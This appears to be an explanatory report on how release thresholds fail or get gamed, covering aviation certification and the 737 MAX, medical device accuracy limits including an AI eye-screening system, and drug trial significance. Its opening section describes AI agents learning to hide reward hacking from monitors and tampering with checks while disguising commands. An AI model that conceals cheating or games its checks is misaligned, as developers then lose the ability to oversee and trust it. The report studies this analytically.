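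A larger penalty helps less than it seems to, because it also increases the incentive to hide cheating rather than cheat openly. Hochberg finds that a penalty can remove concealed cheating only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest work. In his main example, the penalty would have to be more than 8.7 times the reward.

Two other fixes work better in the model. The developer can repair the flaw that rewards cheating, so that even undetected cheating earns nothing, but developers can repair only the flaws they find. The developer can also reward the agent for honestly reporting that a task is impossible. In the example above, that reward would have to exceed 0.50 on tasks the agent knows it can't solve, and the developer would need to do some checking to stop the agent from reporting solvable tasks as impossible.

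The argument is sound under its assumptions, and one experiment that Hochberg cites gives it some support. Researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model detected it cheating. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intentions in its reasoning. The experiment shows that a model can learn to conceal its intentions when training penalises cheating, but it does not show a model falsely passing a check required for release.

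How often this happens in commercial training is much less certain. The result depends on how easily a model can hide its cheating and how much the monitor misses, and developers rarely know either. In simulations with a more realistic learning method, concealed cheating that started out very rare didn't always spread. The Hugging Face incident isn't an example of this either. Agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined, but they discussed the tampering openly in their reasoning, and nothing shows that training against a monitor had taught them to disguise the commands.

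Because of this risk, OpenAI leaves the training rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a run. It is also expanding the separate graders that score how a model completed a task. Hochberg points out that these graders would act as a penalty if they lower the reward when they detect cheating. The new graders will also reward a model for identifying a broken task or stopping safely, which is similar to the second fix in Hochberg's model.

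## How does aviation set failure-rate limits, and why did they not prevent the 737 MAX accidents?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new type of airliner before an airline can carry passengers on it in the United States. Certification is a release gate, and part of it limits how often dangerous failures may happen. For the worst failures, the limit is about one per billion flight hours.

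The Boeing 737 MAX passed this check in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both crashes involved the same flight-control software. Boeing had not rated an unwanted activation of that software as catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply to it.

### One in a billion

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to meet the certification rule, traces the limit to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. They concluded that system faults on Concorde should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

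Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check that total was impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning dangerous states that one or more faults can produce, and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The figure of 100 was an assumption that made the work manageable. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each could meet its own limit while the total risk was three times what the regulators intended. The regulators also started from the existing accident rate, so the limit reflects both what the industry had already achieved and how much harm it could tolerate.

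Less serious failures have easier limits:

| Severity class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
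| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Each step down in severity raises the allowed failure rate 100 times, and for minor failures the manufacturer doesn't have to calculate a rate at all. The limits are also approximate, and in the two most severe classes the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit. This tolerance favours the manufacturer, whereas a guard band would make the limit stricter. However, the FAA also expects manufacturers to make cautious allowances for uncertain data.

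No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also won't accept a low calculated rate on its own if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Three billion hours

The formula that gave 2,995 clean tests for the bank's 0.1% limit gives about three billion clean flight hours for a limit of one failure per billion flight hours. One aircraft would need roughly 340,000 years to fly them, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need about 820 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued in 1993 that testing therefore cannot prove such low failure rates for safety-critical software.

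Actual test programmes are far shorter. The FAA (2020) reports that it analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests when the company changed the MAX after the crashes. Even if all of those had been ordinary flying hours without a failure, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about one per 1,300 hours.

Manufacturers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual components. They work out which combinations of failures would endanger the aircraft and multiply the probabilities. Suppose two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours. Both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the catastrophic limit. But if both draw power from a supply that fails once in 10 million hours, they will fail together at least that often, which is 100 times the limit. The FAA's *System Design Analysis*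 (1982), the first version of the guidance, reported that treating linked failures as independent was the most common difficulty in the calculations the agency received.

Mistakes in software don't fit this method, because a program doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. In 1982, the FAA knew of no valid way to estimate the probability of such mistakes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) still described it as infeasible to assess how many errors remain in finished software. The FAA relies instead on a disciplined development process, which must be more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse.

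Pilot error has no numerical probability either. Under the 1982 guidance, FAA test pilots judged whether a properly trained crew could deal with a failure. If they thought so, the manufacturer could assume the dangerous condition would not occur. The chance of pilot error in the calculation was therefore zero whenever the test pilots judged the task manageable.

### How MCAS got an easier limit

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air) was high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although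 the aircraft had two.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing classified the severity of an unintended MCAS activation. Boeing chose the "major" class for the normal range of flight. It reasoned that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving and could keep the aircraft level with the control column or the stabiliser trim switches. If the movement continued, they would follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim.

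This reasoning depended on pilots reacting quickly. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed the certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move only a little over one degree in that time.

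The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. Test pilots, unlike airline pilots, know which fault is coming and what to do about it. The panel found no studies supporting the guidance and cited research in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event.

Boeing checked its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as a faulty MCAS would, but it did not simulate the failed sensor that could cause the fault. The simulator pilots therefore had only the stabiliser to deal with. On a real flight, the failed sensor would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and trigger alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

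The "major" rating set the limit at one failure per 100,000 hours, 10,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. It also exempted the design from the ban on single failures, so Boeing could rely on one sensor. If Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as catastrophic, the design would have broken that ban no matter how reliable the sensor was. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the FAA's guidance already described safer design principles, and considered Boeing's failure to make more use of them a missed opportunity.

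The rating also depended on an unstated assumption about how well pilots perform. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and causes a crash whenever the crew mishandles it, crews must mishandle it less than once in 10,000 times to keep crashes below one in a billion hours. The guidance did not require anyone to estimate how often crews would mishandle the fault.

The safety analysis rated an MCAS failure as hazardous in a less usual part of the flight envelope (the range of conditions in which the aircraft can fly), with a limit of one failure in 10 million hours. The analysis multiplied the chance of the failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in that part of the envelope. With that factor, MCAS could fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. The panel objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for calculating failure rates.

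Boeing also changed MCAS during development. It had designed the system for high speeds, but in March 2016 it decided to extend it to low speeds to improve how the aircraft behaved near a stall. Pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator, and the severity class stayed the same. But according to the panel, the written safety analysis stopped at Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

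Boeing saw no need to update the analysis because it considered high speed the critical case. It also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, since the crew would return the aircraft to normal trim each time.

A separate Boeing analysis of combined failures might have revealed the problem. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it covered only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated that case as catastrophic, so it didn't revise the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore never covered a false reading from one sensor while the other still worked, the failure that occurred on both accident flights.

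### Three crews

Three crews are known to have faced this fault. The first was flying a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew then trimmed the aircraft by hand and landed safely.

Another crew flew the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push until the last few, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

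On 10 March 2019, the sensors on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX differed by 59 degrees. The flight data suggest that the crew switched off the electric trim, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down and the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that the hand wheel for moving the stabiliser gets harder to turn as speed and the trim error increase. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim appears to have been on again. MCAS then activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

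On both accident flights, the first activation lasted nine or ten seconds, more than twice Boeing's assumed reaction time and long enough to move the stabiliser about 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second. The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. Losing two aircraft out of three is very hard to reconcile with one mistake in 10,000, although three cases are too few to give a precise error rate.

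The FAA's initial remedy also relied on pilots. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, it ordered crews to use a revised runaway-stabiliser procedure while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018, an FAA risk analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have up to 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The limit for catastrophic failures requires each to be so rare that it is not expected even once in the combined life of all aircraft of a type. The FAA nevertheless allowed the MAX to keep flying until 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash.

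### Error, pressure and concealment

Boeing's choice of severity class made certification easier without making the aircraft safer. In that sense, Boeing gamed the limit, whether or not anyone meant to. Whether anyone did varies from one part of the case to another.

Much of the evidence on the severity class is consistent with honest error. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, and the NTSB found those assumptions consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it.

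The FAA was also poorly placed to notice the mistake. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across several documents, none of which gave the FAA's engineers a clear picture of the whole system. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the checking. Their unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS but later delegated it to this unit. The review panel believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

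The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, and suggested conflicting priorities as a possible cause. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed production pressure in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Pressure makes lenient judgements more likely, but the panel's finding does not show that anyone chose the "major" class to meet a deadline.

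The clearest evidence of deliberate concealment concerns pilot training, not the failure-rate calculation. During certification, information about MCAS disappeared from the draft of the pilots' operating manual, so the FAA board that assesses training needs was not fully aware of the system. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

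Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the original certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff wrote the report, took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed, because two aircraft of a compliant design had crashed in less than five months. It also blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of transparency, and called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient".

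Before the MAX could fly again, the FAA required changes to the design itself. The FAA lists seven safety issues, including the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated activations and the difficulty crews had in responding. The revised software compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and always leaves the pilots enough control over the aircraft's pitch. The review also found a very unlikely computer failure that would have required quick action by the crew, and Boeing added a monitor that shuts down the faulty commands. Under a new FAA requirement, safety after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how fast the crew carries out a special procedure.

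### From 1982 to 2024

Boeing followed guidance from 1988. In the original 1982 version, the FAA sorted aircraft functions into non-essential, essential and critical. It limited failures of essential functions to one per 100,000 hours and failures of critical functions to one per billion hours, without explaining where the figures came from.

The 1988 version classified failures as minor, major or catastrophic. The "major" class ranged from failures that caused the occupants some discomfort to ones that left the crew unable to do its job reliably. Acceptable rates for this class ran from one in 100,000 hours to one in a billion hours. The FAA wanted lower rates for the worse failures in the class, but left each manufacturer to agree on a figure with its certification office. Manufacturers could also assume that pilots would respond correctly if the crew had time and the response did not require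 exceptional skill or strength.

European regulators already had a separate "hazardous" class, with a limit of one failure in 10 million hours. A joint working group of regulators and manufacturers recommended updating the American rules, and a 2002 draft included that class. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review complained that the delay in finalizing the update let manufacturers rely on "geriatric guidance". The FAA did not publish the final version, revision 1B, until August 2024.

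Revision 1B kept the one-in-a-billion limit. Among other changes, it added the hazardous class and gave detailed guidance on failures that can go unnoticed for more than one flight. For example, if two failures together would be catastrophic and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that one is already present but hidden, the other may happen no more than about once in a million hours.

The guidance on pilots is also stricter, partly because Congress passed a law in 2020 that called for clearer documentation of failures and pilot response times. The FAA now expects manufacturers to confirm that the right warnings appear and that crews will recognise them and have a reasonable chance of responding in time. Manufacturers should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. That would make it much harder to rate a system like MCAS as "major", since a late response could mean losing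 the aircraft. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to quantify pilot error, so the severity class still rests partly on judgement.

### The fall in accident rates

Despite the MAX accidents, flying has become much safer since the 1960s, when British regulators assumed one severe accident per million flight hours. In 2019, the chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review said that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. If a typical flight lasts two hours, that is one per 5 to 6 million hours, about 80% below the 1960s figure. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure was an estimate and covered "severe" accidents rather than fatal crashes.

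The one-in-a-billion limit can't account for most of this improvement. If system faults caused only a tenth of accidents in the 1960s, eliminating all of them would have cut accidents by 10%. The rest of the improvement must have come mainly from other changes, probably including better training and air traffic control.

The FAA's original, more modest aim was to keep aircraft from becoming more dangerous as they came to depend on more safety-critical systems. Accident rates fell while that dependence grew, which is good evidence that certification as a whole has worked but much weaker evidence for the numerical limits themselves, because the FAA has always combined them with engineering judgement and with design rules such as the one on single failures. The FAA cites this combination as its reason for leaving the limits unchanged.

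The MAX's early record was far worse than the limit allowed. At a rate of one failure per billion flight hours, two failures would take about two billion flight hours on average. Unwanted MCAS activations brought down two aircraft within 22 months of the MAX's first passenger flight.

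## Why have medical devices that met accuracy thresholds failed some patients?

Medical devices have given some patients misleading readings even though the devices met the accuracy limits that applied to them. This differs from the Boeing case, where the strictest aviation limit did not apply because the company had placed its software in a milder class.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets most moderate-risk devices onto the market once the manufacturer shows that they are as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. For common devices, its guidance recommends tests and numerical limits, but a manufacturer can propose another approach. A new kind of device has no similar device to match, so its manufacturer may have to run a trial against minimum scores fixed in advance.

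### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the arteries that is carrying oxygen. Doctors use the reading to decide who needs oxygen or hospital admission. Analysing blood taken from an artery is more reliable.

To test an oximeter, researchers lower the oxygen that healthy volunteers breathe until their saturation falls towards 70%, and compare the oximeter's readings with blood samples taken at the same moments. The usual metric is the root-mean-square error:

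error = √(average of (reading − true saturation)²)

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013) gives a typical error limit of 3.0% for finger clips and 3.5% for ear clips and sensors that use reflected light. The FDA has explained that with an error of 3%, about two-thirds of readings will be accurate to within three percentage points, and about 95% to within six.

The FDA's 2013 guidance on pulse oximeters recommends testing with at least 10 volunteers and 200 pairs of readings. At least two volunteers, or 15% of the group if that is more, should have dark skin. The error limit applies to everyone's readings pooled together, so an oximeter can pass even if it is inaccurate for the volunteers with dark skin.

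Suppose eight volunteers have light skin and two have dark skin, and each provides 20 pairs. The readings scatter randomly around their average with a standard deviation of two points. For light skin the average is correct, but for dark skin it is four points too high. The squared error averages 2² = 4 for the first group and 2² + 4² = 20 for the second, so the pooled error is

√(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20) = 2.7%

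The oximeter passes, although its error for the two volunteers with dark skin is 4.5%. With five volunteers in each group, the pooled error would be 3.5% and it would fail. When a patient's true saturation is 87%, which is dangerously low, the oximeter shows more than 92% about 0.6% of the time on light skin and 31% of the time on dark skin.

Hospital records show the same pattern. Between January and July 2020, oximeters at the University of Michigan Hospital gave 749 readings of 92–96% for Black patients who also had an arterial blood test within ten minutes. In 11.7% of these cases the true saturation was below 88%, compared with 3.6% of 2,778 such readings for White patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, the figures were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for White patients. Race is only a rough guide to skin tone, and saturation can change in ten minutes,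 but neither problem easily explains a roughly threefold gap in both sets of records.

The gap also appears outside intensive care. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that pulse oximeters missed low oxygen more often in Black patients on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of the research, found fairly consistent evidence that patients whose low oxygen is missed do worse, but too little evidence to say firmly how much the racial gap in readings affects patients' health.

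### A small bias near a cut-off

The best measurements of the effect of skin tone on oximeter readings come from England. During the covid-19 pandemic, the National Health Service lent oximeters to patients at home and told them to seek medical help if the reading was 94% or lower, and to go to an emergency department if it was 92% or lower. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these oximeter models on 903 intensive care patients, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of inferring it from race.

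At the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. Even an error this small can push a reading over a cut-off. Patients with readings above 94% would have been told to stay at home. Among patients whose true saturation was 92% or lower, the share of readings above 94% ranged across the five models from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. False alarms were less common for dark skin because the same upward shift made readings less likely to fall below the cut-off.

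The root-mean-square error showed no clear pattern by skin tone. Random error dominates it, and because errors are squared, a small bias adds little to the total. If random error is 2.5 percentage points, a bias of 1.5 points raises the total only to 2.9, still within the limit. Martin and colleagues therefore criticise the international standard for oximeters, which relies on this metric alone, requires only 10 people and sets no requirement for skin tone.

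Their patients were critically ill, and poor circulation can make the bias worse, so the exact rates may not hold for people at home. Another study, *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* (Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026), found no clear effect of skin tone in the three oximeters it tested, although two of them missed the FDA's 2013 criteria. The size of the bias evidently depends on the model, which is a reason to test each one properly.

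### The FDA's draft limits

In February 2021, the FDA issued a safety notice warning that skin pigmentation can affect pulse oximeter readings. Its outside advisers met in 2022 and 2024, and in January 2025 it published *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, a draft replacement for its 2013 guidance.

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Pairs of readings | At least 200 | At least 3,000 |
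| Skin tone | At least two people with dark skin, or 15% if that is more | At least 25% of volunteers in each of three skin-tone groups |
| Root-mean-square error | Typically up to 3.0% or 3.5%, depending on the sensor | Below 3% for every sensor type, including the upper end of the confidence interval |
| Difference in average error between skin-tone groups | No limit | Below 1.5 points at true saturations above 85%, and below 3.5 points from 70% to 85% |

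In 2022, the advisers proposed lowering the limit on overall error. The FDA kept it at 3% for finger clips but asked manufacturers to show with statistical confidence that the error is below that limit, which works as a guard band. The limit on differences between groups is the larger change. The oximeter in the example above would fail it, because its average error differs by four points between light and dark skin.

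Martin and colleagues think the new limit may still be too loose. A difference of 1.5 points is at the upper end of what they measured, and differences of that size came with large gaps in how often low oxygen was missed. The manufacturers' trade group AdvaMed, by contrast, accused the FDA of demanding more clinical testing without sufficient justification, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. AdvaMed and another trade group also objected that the draft departs from the international standard it cites. Lipnick, Ehie and other oximeter researchers welcome the change but warn that, without refinement, the guidance could have several unintended negative consequences, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*.

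The choice of limit greatly affects which products pass. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* compared 34 oximeters using groups of 24 volunteers. Twenty-two met the 2013 limit of 3%, but only one met the criteria the researchers expected from the FDA. This result may exaggerate the effect of the expected criteria, because a group of 24 gives wide confidence intervals and more oximeters passed when the groups were larger.

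The same simulations showed that 18 of the 34 could pass or fail depending on which volunteers were in the group. A manufacturer could exploit this by recruiting selectively or by repeating a failed study with new people, but nothing in this research shows that any did. A simpler explanation for the known failures is that the FDA chose a metric that hides a bias in one group, then accepted samples too small to reveal it.

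The draft is still not in force. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it only as "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the agency made finalising it a second-tier priority for the following twelve months, meaning it will publish the final version if resources permit. Until then, the 2013 guidance still applies, and testing on two volunteers with dark skin can be enough.

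### Blood glucose meters

People with diabetes use glucose meters to test a drop of blood from a fingertip, and many choose an insulin dose based on the result. Regulators count a reading as accurate if it falls within a set distance of a laboratory result (the tolerance band), and they require 95% of readings to do so.

| Standard | Band for 95% of readings |
|---|---|
| International standard, 2003 | Within 15 mg/dL if true glucose is below 75 mg/dL, otherwise within 20% |
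| International standard, 2013 | Within 15 mg/dL if true glucose is below 100 mg/dL, otherwise within 15% |
| FDA guidance for home meters, 2016 | Within 15% at all levels, with 99% of readings within 20% |

For someone whose true glucose is 300 mg/dL, reducing the allowed error from 20% to 15% narrows the acceptable readings from 240–360 to 255–345. At low levels, the difference can affect whether a person acts, because people usually consider glucose of 70 mg/dL or less too low. When the true value is 70, the 2003 standard accepts a reading of 85, whereas the FDA's band ends at about 80.

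A band counts how many readings fall outside it but ignores how far outside they are, which is the opposite weakness to that of the root-mean-square error. Someone who tests four times a day takes 1,460 readings a year, and under the 2003 band 73 of them could be wrong by any amount. The FDA's second requirement allows only about 15 to be off by more than 20%.

The 5% allowance can also hide errors concentrated in one group of patients. Many meters read too high when the blood contains few red cells, as in anaemia. If 4% of the people in a study had severe anaemia and the meter misread all their samples, it could still pass. The 2013 standard and the FDA's guidance therefore call for manufacturers to test separately how the red-cell count affects readings.

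Klonoff, Parkes and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of the Accuracy of 18 Marketed Blood Glucose Monitors*, checked whether meters on sale were as accurate as these standards require. They bought 18 FDA-cleared models through ordinary consumer outlets. These models made up about 90% of the meters in use from 2013 to 2015. They ran three studies with 1,035 people in total, testing each model on about 115 people per study. A reading counted as accurate if it was within 15% of the reference value, or within 15 mg/dL when that value was below 100 mg/dL. The pass mark was slightly more lenient than the regulators' own.

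Only six meters passed all three studies, while five passed two, three passed one, and four passed none. A borderline meter had three chances to fail, so the four that failed every time are the clearest cases of poor accuracy.

These results don't prove that manufacturers gamed the original tests. The meters were on sale before the FDA's 2016 guidance, so they hadn't needed to meet its tighter band to get clearance. An unchanged meter could be well inside the old limits and outside the new ones. Accuracy also depends on disposable test strips, which vary between batches, and a manufacturer's study covers only some batches. Selective testing by the manufacturer could produce the same gap between its results and an independent retest. These three explanations have different remedies. A tighter band addresses the first but does little about strips that get worse after clearance.

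### An AI that screens for eye disease

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. The system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, blood vessel damage that can cause blindness. If it finds more than mild disease, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR. The trial enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics who had diabetes but no known history of retinopathy. An independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes to establish who had the disease. The minimums set in advance were 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the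 share of people without it whom the system clears).

| | System reported disease | System reported no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No more than mild disease | 65 | 556 | 621 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity 89.5%, or 87.2% and 90.7% after a correction for how the trial recruited its participants. Both were above the minimums. But the confidence interval for the corrected sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% minimum. A system with a true sensitivity of 84% would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching 85% on 198 people with the disease. It was much more certain that specificity met its minimum, because the lower bound of its interval was 88.3%.

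The system missed the disease in 25 people, but a minimum of 85% allows for up to 29 such misses, so they don't show that the threshold failed. Whether that many misses is acceptable depends on what would have happened to patients without the system. In a trial that Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, clinics offered young people with diabetes either an immediate examination by this AI or a referral to an eye specialist. All of the first group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the second. If only 22% of patients see a specialist, even one who never misses a case would find far fewer cases than a system that examines everyone and detects 87% of them. The participants were 8 to 21 years old, though, and the FDA had authorised the system only for people aged 22 and over, so the gain for adults may be different.

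Performance in ordinary care also depends on the quality of the photographs and on how disease is defined. Van der Heijden, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR on 1,415 people with type 2 diabetes in the Netherlands. Only 898 (63%) had images good enough for both the system and the specialists who graded them. In the American trial, where operators had standardised training, the system produced a result for 96% of participants.

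Among those 898 people, the system's sensitivity was 91% when the specialists used one grading scale and 68% when they used another. Only 22 people needed referral under the first scale, compared with 73 under the second, so the extra cases were presumably milder and harder to detect. With the same photographs, the system would therefore pass or fail an 85% minimum depending on the scale. The 91% figure is also very uncertain because it is based on only 22 cases.

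Specificity was about 85% on both scales, but the disease was much rarer than in the American trial. On the first scale, only 12% of the people the system flagged needed a referral, compared with 73% in the trial. A clinic that relied on the trial's figures could send far more healthy people to specialists than it expected.

The American trial shows no sign of gaming, since the accuracy minimums were set beforehand and an independent centre provided the reference grades. The trial's sample is a more plausible explanation for any failures. The results support using IDx-DR in clinics that have similar patients and take equally good photographs, but they are weaker evidence for using it elsewhere.

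### Rules for updating an AI device

A glucose meter's design may stay the same for years, but a developer can retrain an AI device every few months. Under the usual rules, manufacturers must submit a new application to the FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This process is slow and discourages them from fixing known weaknesses.

Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan as part of a device's original application, and the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), reissued it in August 2025.

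A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, such as making an eye-screening system work with a new camera. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the system, and release the update, and it specifies the scores the new version must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The final guidance also has a section on tracking versions, as Al-Faruque (2024) notes in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*. Without version records, a hospital that reports a fault might not know which version caused it.

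The plan for the eye-screening system could require a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 82.5% on 1,000 new patients photographed with the new camera. If the retrained version reached only 83% sensitivity, the manufacturer couldn't lower the threshold afterwards to release it under the plan. It would have to improve the system or submit a new application. Testing many retrained versions on the same 1,000 patients would still inflate the best score, so the plan also needs to limit how often the manufacturer can use the test data.

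A plan can also repeat the original test's mistake of pooling errors across skin tones. Suppose the oximeter in the earlier example used AI to interpret its light signals, and its plan required only a pooled error of 3% or less. An update reduces random error from 2 points to 1.5 for everyone but raises the bias on dark skin from 4 points to 5. The pooled error stays at 2.7%, so the manufacturer could release the update under the plan. At a true saturation of 87%, the chance of a reading above 92% would rise from 31% to 50% for patients with dark skin. A separate limit for each skin-tone group would block the update if the test included enough people from each group to measure the difference.

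## How well do drug approval thresholds track benefit to patients?

Unlike the makers of most moderate-risk devices, the maker of a new drug must usually show the FDA through clinical trials that the product works. A trial normally counts as positive if its p-value is below 0.05, a threshold that limits how often a useless drug passes by luck. Meeting the threshold doesn't show that the benefit is large enough to matter or that the trial measured the right thing. For example, two heart drugs improved the measurement doctors relied on but killed patients.

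### What a second trial adds

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect. The 0.05 level counts differences in both directions, but only a difference in the drug's favour helps the company. A useless drug therefore has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial. Its chance of passing two independent trials is

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600

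How much this protects patients depends on how many candidate drugs work. The table shows the average results for 1,000 candidates if each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works.

| Candidates that work | Trials required | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 500 | 2 | 405 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
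| 100 | 1 | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 | 2 | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |

The second trial removes nearly all the false passes, but it also rejects a tenth of the working drugs that passed the first. A second trial matters most when few candidates work. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) likewise warns that one trial at the usual significance level may let through too many useless drugs when scientists poorly understand the disease and the drug's action. In such cases, the agency may expect a stricter level.

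A single larger trial can give the same protection against luck. If the company must meet a threshold of 0.000625 in one trial, it needs a little under twice as many patients as in an ordinary trial, and a working drug passes 90% of the time instead of 81%.

Neither approach protects against a flaw in the trial design. Suppose patients can guess from side effects whether they are getting the drug, and this gives a useless drug a 30% chance of passing each trial. It would pass two identical trials 9% of the time, 144 times as often as in the calculation above. Running extra trials also weakens the rule, since a company that runs five trials of a useless drug has about a 1-in-170 chance of getting at least two positive results. Under the FDA's draft, reviewers should therefore consider all relevant trials, and a well-run trial that finds no effect can count against the positive ones.

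A drug can also pass with a real but trivial effect. Suppose it improves a symptom score by a twentieth of a standard deviation, too little for most patients to notice. A trial with 200 people in each group would show a statistically significant benefit about 7% of the time, and one with 7,000 in each group would do so 84% of the time, so the company could greatly raise its chance of passing just by enrolling more people. To prevent this, the FDA also requires the effect to be clinically meaningful, which it judges without a fixed threshold.

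### The FDA's move to one trial

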